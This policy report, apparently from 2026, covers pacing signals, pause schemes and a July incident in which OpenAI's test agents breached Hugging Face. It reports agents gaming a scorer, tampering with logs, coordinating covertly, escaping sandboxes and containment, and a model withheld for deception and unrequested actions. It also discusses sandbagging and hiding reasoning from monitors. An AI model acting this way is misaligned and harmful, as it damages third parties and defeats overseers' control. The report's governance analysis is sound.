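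Public measurements also lag behind developers' internal models. If those models follow the same trend, one that spends six weeks in internal use, as Mythos Preview did, starts that period at about 1.3 times the public frontier. With GPT-4's six months, the factor would be 3.2.

The same arithmetic can turn a measurement into an estimate of the time left. If a danger arises at horizon *H*\* and the best model is now at *H*, the months remaining are

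3.6 × log₂(*H*\*/*H*).

If *H* is 27 hours and a danger arises at *H*\* = 100 hours, about 6.8 months remain. The 100 hours is only an illustration, and nobody knows *H*\* for real dangers.

### Why a longer horizon is only a rough guide to danger

Multiplying an AI's time horizon by a given amount does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so current models are less affected.

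The tasks also cover only some kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding success. A horizon measured on software tasks is little direct evidence of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Even in software, models do worse on ordinary work than on METR's self-contained tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time-horizon estimates on METR's scale with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-scale figures from a separate capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks and substantially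 worse when people judge the work as a whole.

How much this matters depends on the danger. An attacker who uses a model to break into a computer can tell at once whether the attack worked, and can try again if it didn't. METR's tasks resemble that fairly well. Automating AI research also requires choosing what to study and recognizing a useful result, so a long time horizon on software tasks could cause a false alarm about that danger.

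### When each signal arrives

Planned training compute, the computing power a developer intends to use for a new model, is the earliest signal. A developer must secure the chips before training starts, so officials could learn of a large run in time to forbid it. But the size of a run is an incomplete guide to what the model will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers compute alone a poor basis for pacing, because efficiency gains appear to explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

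Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests reporting how a company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic also plans to have such figures monitored by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's.

Once training starts, a developer can track pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts text. Researchers can use it to forecast how capable the model will be. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven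 times as fast.

They date the change to February 2026, nine months before anyone outside OpenAI had the data. At the November rate, time horizons grow 5.7-fold in nine months. OpenAI couldn't have been sure of the change in February, because a change of trend is visible only after several more models, but it must have known well before the public did. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the change is a measurement artifact, but doubts it.

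Loss does not capture what a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. At OpenAI, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved considerably over those almost three years. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists similar cases from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A government that relied on loss alone would have missed most of the progress of those years.

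Tests before release measure the trained model directly. METR could in theory run its roughly 1,000 attempts in a day, but repairs, restarts and checks for cheating stretch the work to at least one or two weeks. If testing starts on the first day of a six-week internal period, officials have at most four or five weeks left to decide, and they have less time if the developer starts testing later.

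Incident reports usually come too late to prevent the first harm, although they may prevent the next one. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, harm occurred even before release. An employee can raise the alarm at any stage and reveal something no test will show, such as a decision to skip the tests, but a government cannot rely on employees to risk their jobs.

| Signal | Earliest arrival | What officials learn | Main weakness |
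|---|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Before training | How large the run is | Misses gains in efficiency |
| Pretraining loss | During training | How strong the base model will be | Misses later reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | Between rounds of training, or in internal use | What the model can do | Slow, and open to error |
| Incident reports | After something goes wrong | What harm can occur | Too late for the first harm |
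| Whistleblowers | Any stage | What the developer hides or skips | Unpredictable |

Some laws now require developers to report early. Without such a duty, outsiders see only what a company agrees to show. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was able to publish its main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the central estimate: progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. A government would need its own access to judge whether the estimate justified ordering a slowdown.

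### Misses and false alarms

A test causes a false alarm when it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and a miss when it makes the model look safer than it is. Ordinary measurement error can cause either. For example, Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

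Cotra predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, but by March thought that was much too low. The 27 hours reported in November was close to the January forecast. The comparison is loose because the November tasks were different, but it is a reason not to act on one noisy reading.

Other errors come from the choice of tasks, software and analysis. Switching to the January task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, although neither model had changed. On the older tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with one set of testing software and 6.0 minutes with another. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift horizons by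 a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, these errors correspond to the following amounts of progress.

| Source of error | Ratio between estimates | Equivalent months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling mistake | up to 1.25 | up to 1.2 |
| Testing software, GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| New task set, GPT-5 | 1.55 | 2.3 |
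| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Whole confidence interval, Opus 4.6 | 12.5 | 13 |

The first four could use up much of the 6.8 months in the earlier example, and the last is almost twice as long. If a rule defined its capability threshold in hours, a regulator would also have to decide which part of the interval counts. With an interval as wide as that for Opus 4.6, acting when the upper end crossed the threshold would mean intervening about nine months earlier than waiting for the central estimate. Waiting for the lower end would add about four months to the central estimate's date. Acting earlier causes more false alarms and acting later causes more misses, and only better tests reduce both.

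A weak result can also reflect a poor setup, since a model may need particular tools, instructions or more computing time to do its best. The GPT-4o result is a small example. METR tries to avoid this by adjusting the setup on a separate group of tasks before the main test, but someone who later puts more effort into the same model may still get better results from it.

More worryingly, the model itself may behave differently when it detects a test. It might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it believes someone is watching. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had another AI review GPT-5's written reasoning as part of its evaluation. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, but it also uncovered many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. METR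 also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

Such checks may not keep working. Pachocki expects more capable models to become better at recognizing evaluations, and the main current methods of checking their behavior to get worse. Since a model can hide an ability but can hardly fake a working solution to a task it can't do, a regulator should give more weight to an alarming result from a very capable model, once evaluators have ruled out cheating, than to a reassuring one.

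### Coordinated pausing

One early plan for tying a pause to test results came from the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when any frontier developer found a sufficiently dangerous capability, all of them should stop some of their work. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
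2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and release of similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, who pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
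5. Developers resume once they meet set safety thresholds.

The third step eases the competitive pressure that makes voluntary restraint hard. A developer that would have to stop alone has a reason not to look for dangers, and that reason is weaker if its rivals must also stop. However, the rule can hold back a developer whose own model is safe, and Alaga and Schuett leave open which models count as "similar".

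They describe four versions, each of which relies on something different to make developers comply:

- Public pressure on developers that pause voluntarily.
- An agreement among the developers.
- Contracts with a single auditor, who tests every participant's models and informs the others of a failure.
- A law that requires both the tests and the pause.

The first three need the developers' consent, and agreements among competitors to stop work could violate antitrust law. The fourth is a mandated slowdown. If the law specified in advance which test result triggers a pause, it could cut decision delay to a few days, since officials would only need to confirm the result. Detection delay would remain, and a developer that skipped the tests would have no result to report. For that case, Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programs and giving an outside body the power to inspect documents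 and interview employees.

They do not say what result should count as failing. They want a very high threshold, because a pause is disruptive, but also one that doesn't miss dangerous models. Because of the errors above, no single threshold can fully satisfy both aims. A less disruptive intermediate step would help, such as briefly halting internal use while a second team repeats the test.

### How specific the developers' own triggers are

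Most leading developers have since published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and respond to dangers. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In their view, a good framework states a measurable level of risk, the protection required at that level, and a commitment to pause if the protection isn't ready.

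Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, and a company may act more or less carefully than its document suggests.

The wording on pauses was especially loose. Most companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as stopping development, and it was unclear who had the final say. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the categories they already listed. An outside official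 reading these documents could rarely predict which test result would make a company stop.

Developers have not moved toward firmer triggers since then. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had the best score, replaced its original commitment to pause. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. That would be more concrete than "as appropriate". Pachocki expects major new capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers have not yet agreed on a limit or a milestone.

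A common limit would first require comparable measurements. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces, which lowers their loss per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, but warns that developers could shift the loss by changing how they train or test. They might also respond to a loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says could be more dangerous. According to oaoage, Anthropic would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to game than a single number, but developers could also argue longer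 about whether they had exceeded the limit.

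## Harm before release in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Capability tests can cause harm. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, AI agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

### The attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, staff ran it without some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was a copy of a model that used software tools to work on a task in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Some agents ran on the prototype and others on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public the same month.

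The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents rarely gave up on these, and the longer they worked, the more often they turned to forbidden methods. They began exchanging messages through a shared internal server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among these 198.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. Perez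 (2026), citing the full investigation in *The Law of Stop*, reports more than 70,000 messages in total and says that 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes the attack as a familiar kind of cheating, in which agents looked for the answers online, but the investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators' reading is more troubling because the scorer was the check on the agents' work. However, OpenAI found little evidence that the agents also tried to mislead human reviewers.

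Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's first public report on the incident and later updates to it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### Who noticed, and when

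The last column counts from July 11, when agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face.

| Date | Event | Who knew | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team, at around that time | 46 before |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym; they let the run continue | OpenAI's on-call staff | 14 before |
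| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the shared server, and rebuild it | OpenAI's incident responders | 6 before |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI | 4 before |
| July 11 | Agents breach Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion from an unknown source | The public | 5 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 after |
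| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | The public | 10 after |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

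OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. Its July 19 alert was for a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI anyway, because its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach and nine days after the breach began.

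The inadequate response to the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. On June 27, responders already knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On July 5, they found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They fixed the flaws they knew about, but the leaders of incident response did not understand how significant the messages between agents were, and testing restarted two days later. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

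Outsiders have not been able to check the account of the three missed warnings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three warnings came before that period. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions beyond what the text marks, so the narrow scope limited the investigation more than the redactions did. One commenter on the forum version of the *Brief independent investigation* wanted the law to compel access after sufficiently severe incidents, similar to the access US transport accident investigators have. Investigators with such powers could have asked why staff let the run continue on June 27.

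### What a regulator could have known

A rule that applied only at release would have missed the prototype. It would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably in the customer version, with its safeguards on. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. An inspector who examined only that version could therefore have correctly approved it and learned nothing about the danger inside the company.

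A regulator that received reports about internal use would have had a better chance of intervening in time. If May 26 counts as the day the danger became detectable, the *R* of the time budget was 46 days. If, for illustration, a developer had two weeks to report an incident and the government took two more to decide, a report of the May 26 incident would have led to an order by June 23, 18 days before the breach. With the same delays, a report of the June 27 incident would have led to an order on July 25, two weeks after the breach.

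The order could have been limited to stopping one set of tests until staff understood what the agents were doing, which would have held up little of OpenAI's other work. A developer might prefer such an order to a later pause in training.

Officials might not have recognized the danger. OpenAI's responders knew the systems far better than any regulator would, and they decided the run could continue. A report of agents leaving notes on a server might have looked like a minor fault, especially among many other reports.

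A regulator might have had an advantage over OpenAI's staff because it could combine reports from several places. By June 19, an administrator of a German wiki was deleting pages that AI agents had written there, including some about getting around restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. An official with both a complaint about the wiki and OpenAI's June 27 alert could have noticed that agents were using other people's systems to communicate in two unrelated places. That would have been a stronger reason to stop the tests than either report alone. But the wiki's administrator would have needed somewhere to send a complaint, and someone would have had to trace the pages to OpenAI.

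The training records also contained warning signs. When OpenAI searched them after the attack, it found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the prototype. The more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents had also risen sharply. Until then, OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs. Internal use was partly hidden from the company as well as from the government, so a duty to report what the company knew would not have revealed these signs unless a regulator had also required the monitoring.

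OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is enough time for the company's staff to stop a test, but not for a government to receive a report, assess it and issue an order. For dangers that develop this fast, the government has to decide beforehand what will trigger a stop and who must carry it out.

A law could require developers to adopt a procedure like OpenAI's new one and let inspectors check that staff follow it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring requires substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

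### OpenAI's pauses

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off internet access for much of its research system. It then shut down the prototype and related models, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of them. A broader slowdown followed, with a second pause and a cancelled release in September.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
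|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training pause | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research that met new security rules | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| Hold on the largest run | The attack, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in the Astra model | Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements in place |
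| Second training pause | A model's escape on September 20 | 11 days | Training of the latest models | Products already on the market | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and actions beyond what users had asked for | No end date | A release planned for October | Earlier Astra model on the market | None announced |

The public heard about the first training pause after it was over. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the length of the pause but no start or end date. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the largest run was still on hold at that point. The hold on that run therefore lasted at least ten days, and at most 39 days if it began on July 20, when OpenAI identified its agents.

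OpenAI already had a second reason for caution in Astra, its next major model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved safety research to the new systems first.

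Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. From these public announcements alone, US officials had almost four weeks' warning before the release that the model might be dangerous, but they did not order a slowdown.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and disclosed that the large run had restarted on August 28. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with added protections against misuse, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

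OpenAI's incident report connects the second training pause to an event on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An internal research model had escaped a restricted training environment, and the kill switch, the mechanism for shutting it down, had failed. OpenAI halted training of its latest models about five days later, on September 25, within hours of disclosing a separate matter, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the disclosure and the pause together, so it was easy at first to mistake the agents' behavior for the trigger.

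OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It gave no test that an outsider could apply, and it alone decided when it had met this condition. The August condition was somewhat more concrete because OpenAI described the isolation and monitoring it was adding, but the company again judged the result itself.

Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said development had to be safe inside the company as well as for users. Cancelling a release alone does not ensure this, because staff can still use the model for research. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI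 had gone further and locked away the prototype's weights.

### Did voluntary action work?

OpenAI took these measures without an order from any government. It delayed its own most valuable work, published a long account of its failures, and cancelled a product shortly before launch. It also acted faster than most governments could have. A government that took a month to confirm what happened in July would have issued its first order after the two-week pause had ended.

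The time seems to have improved safety somewhat. OpenAI built a test in which agents faced the hardest ExploitGym tasks and could attack the systems around them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra did in none. Part of the improvement may come from work that began before the attack. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better in it, so the result does not show how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar setting.

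The first pause did not prevent another escape, which happened on September 20, 23 days after the largest run restarted under the new requirements. The stricter systems may have prevented other escapes, which would leave no public trace, but they did not make it safe to resume training, as OpenAI had expected they would. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that voluntary action can work, because OpenAI found a problem in the model and kept the model from customers.

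OpenAI's pause was also only partial. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes by OpenAI's evaluation agents within three weeks, all before the company announced in August that it would slow Astra. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI released Astra six days after the largest run restarted. The delay gave staff time to repair their systems but did little to slow the technology. At the growth rate METR measured in November, a two-week delay amounts to about 9% growth in time horizon.

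Competitors did not have to pause when OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic considered its own guardrails enough to prevent the kind of behavior that had led OpenAI to pause. Anthropic itself later delayed training and a release. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, but in the race model, a developer that slows down alone risks losing to one that does not, so its willingness to slow down twice is weak evidence that it would do so a fifth or sixth time.

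Voluntary action also works best with a developer that needs the least supervision. OpenAI had a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability, the staff to investigate an attack, and a reputation to protect after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. A firm that neglected safety might have no useful logs and might not want to look for any. If its agents attacked a company with weaker defenses than Hugging Face's, perhaps nobody would trace the attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

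The US government showed little interest in making a slowdown compulsory, even though agents had used access keys they found to collect data from the Department of Education. They obtained only public information, and OpenAI warned the agencies concerned. President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because others wanted to stop American progress while the US was ahead of China.

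Even a government that wanted to intervene would have depended on OpenAI's ability to carry out an order. In July, the company reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family within three days, then found another version still running on July 29. In September, the kill switch failed. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, the main thing missing was technical capacity for AI agents and legal authority for economic and informational harms. A government that wants to halt dangerous internal tests therefore has to make developers prove in advance that they can shut down every copy of a model.

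## A government request before the release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, US officials asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, and the company delayed it for 13 days. The Hugging Face attack began two days after the release. The model was already finished when officials made their request, so the episode gives a good idea of what a government can still achieve at the last stage before release.

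### What the government had in place

By June 2026, US officials had two ways to see a frontier model before the public did, and both depended on the developer's consent.

The older one was a set of testing agreements, which an unsafe developer could decline to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the government turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a year later. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The center, part of the Commerce Department, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and other misuse. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier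 developer.

President Trump added the second on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three of its provisions matter here:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also choose those partners together with officials.
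- A clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the part of the order on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days count back from release to partners, not to the public, so officials could see a model while the developer was still using it only internally. Mythos Preview spent six weeks in internal use. A full 30-day window would have opened 12 days after that use began, so Anthropic could have complied without showing officials an unfinished model or making its partners wait. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order had set 90 days. That window would have opened seven weeks before internal use began, and Anthropic would have had to do one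 or the other.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary review could miss a danger if developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short. The criteria are narrow in that they concern only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had no unusual hacking ability would not qualify.

The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. GPT-5.6 was ready in June, so officials had to improvise.

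### The request and the release

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department uses export controls against two Anthropic models |
| June 24 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tells staff about the government's request |
| June 26 | OpenAI starts a limited preview in place of the general release it had planned |
| July 7 | OpenAI announces that general release will follow in two days |
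| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), they cited security concerns, and it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. "Request" may be too mild a word, since the technology site Techopedia mentions a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval.

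*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reports that customers needed government clearance before they could get access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. About 20 organizations received access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

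OpenAI complied but objected in public. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The company argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the delay as the quickest route to a general release, and said it was working with the administration on a reusable process. It expected the preview to last a couple of weeks (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

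That estimate was right. OpenAI announced late on July 7 that the general release would be on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had approved it, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) covered the release on July 9.

### Safety work during the preview

Most of the safety work that OpenAI has described took place before the preview. The company spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, tricks that defeat a model's safeguards in many situations. Outside specialists also looked for weaknesses by hand.

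During the preview, OpenAI planned to continue the manual testing, check whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, and use the partners' feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks. Some of the work in those two weeks may therefore have made the safeguards less strict, though more precise.

Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with US officials. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The terms of the general release may reflect some of these changes. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI began requiring hardware-backed passkeys from certain users of its most cyber-focused models and was further restricting access for high-risk organizations and places. OpenAI mentioned neither measure in its June announcement, but it may have planned them regardless of the talks.

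At general release, OpenAI still reported about 700,000 hours of automated testing. Either it did little more of this testing during the preview, or it did not update the figure. The June announcement also does not identify any fault that officials had found or any test that the model had to pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model became safer in those 13 days.

Two of the three warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack came during the preview, when officials were checking a list of customers and OpenAI was failing to contain its agents in its own network. According to OpenAI, only its own staff knew of the warnings. The company resumed its hacking tests on July 7, the same day it announced the general release. Some of the agents in those tests ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the new model.

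### What a short look at a finished model can change

Access is the easiest thing to change. A government that approves each customer can keep a model away from most attackers for as long as the developer cooperates. It can also extend the restriction on access if testers find something alarming.

Safeguards around the model can improve in days too. OpenAI uses separate programs, called classifiers, to check GPT-5.6's output for signs of misuse as the model produces it. In high-risk cases, a larger model reviews the conversation before the user sees the answer. If a tester finds a way around these checks, the company can adjust them without retraining GPT-5.6. Two weeks is enough time to fix several such gaps if someone finds them.

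Defenders can use the time to look for flaws in their own software before attackers get the same tool. But thirteen days is short, because after finding a flaw they still have to write a patch, test it and get people to install it. Perez notes that Anthropic gave roughly fifty partner organizations access to Mythos Preview from early April. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as good as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing a third as much text. Anthropic's partners could therefore search for similar flaws for eleven weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview began, which probably helped them more than the preview did.

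By this point, officials can no longer change most training choices. For example, OpenAI tested how often GPT-5.6 Sol could shape its written reasoning when told to, since a model that can do this may also be able to hide what it is thinking. It succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for its predecessor. The rate is still low, but officials concerned about the increase could not have reversed it with a better classifier. They would have had to ask for more training, and removing unwanted material from the original training data would have meant retraining the model from scratch.

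The request also did not restrict internal use. OpenAI's staff could keep using GPT-5.6 for programming and AI research during the preview, so the company lost two weeks of sales but not necessarily any progress toward its next model. In the race model's terms, officials postponed part of the income from a product without changing the developer's speed. That is a reasonable response to the danger that criminals will buy access, but it does not address dangers that arise inside the company. For those, the time budget had been shrinking since internal use began.

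A longer review would help somewhat, but only if the reviewers know what to look for. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, as saying that the government had dismissed the risks for too long and so had not hired the experts it needed. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have, since the order relies on existing budgets.

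### Licensing without rules

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit its own release, having seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Officials then told OpenAI when it could sell the model. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework and declined to publish it. The think tank accepts that none of these steps alone creates a licensing system, but thinks that together they do.

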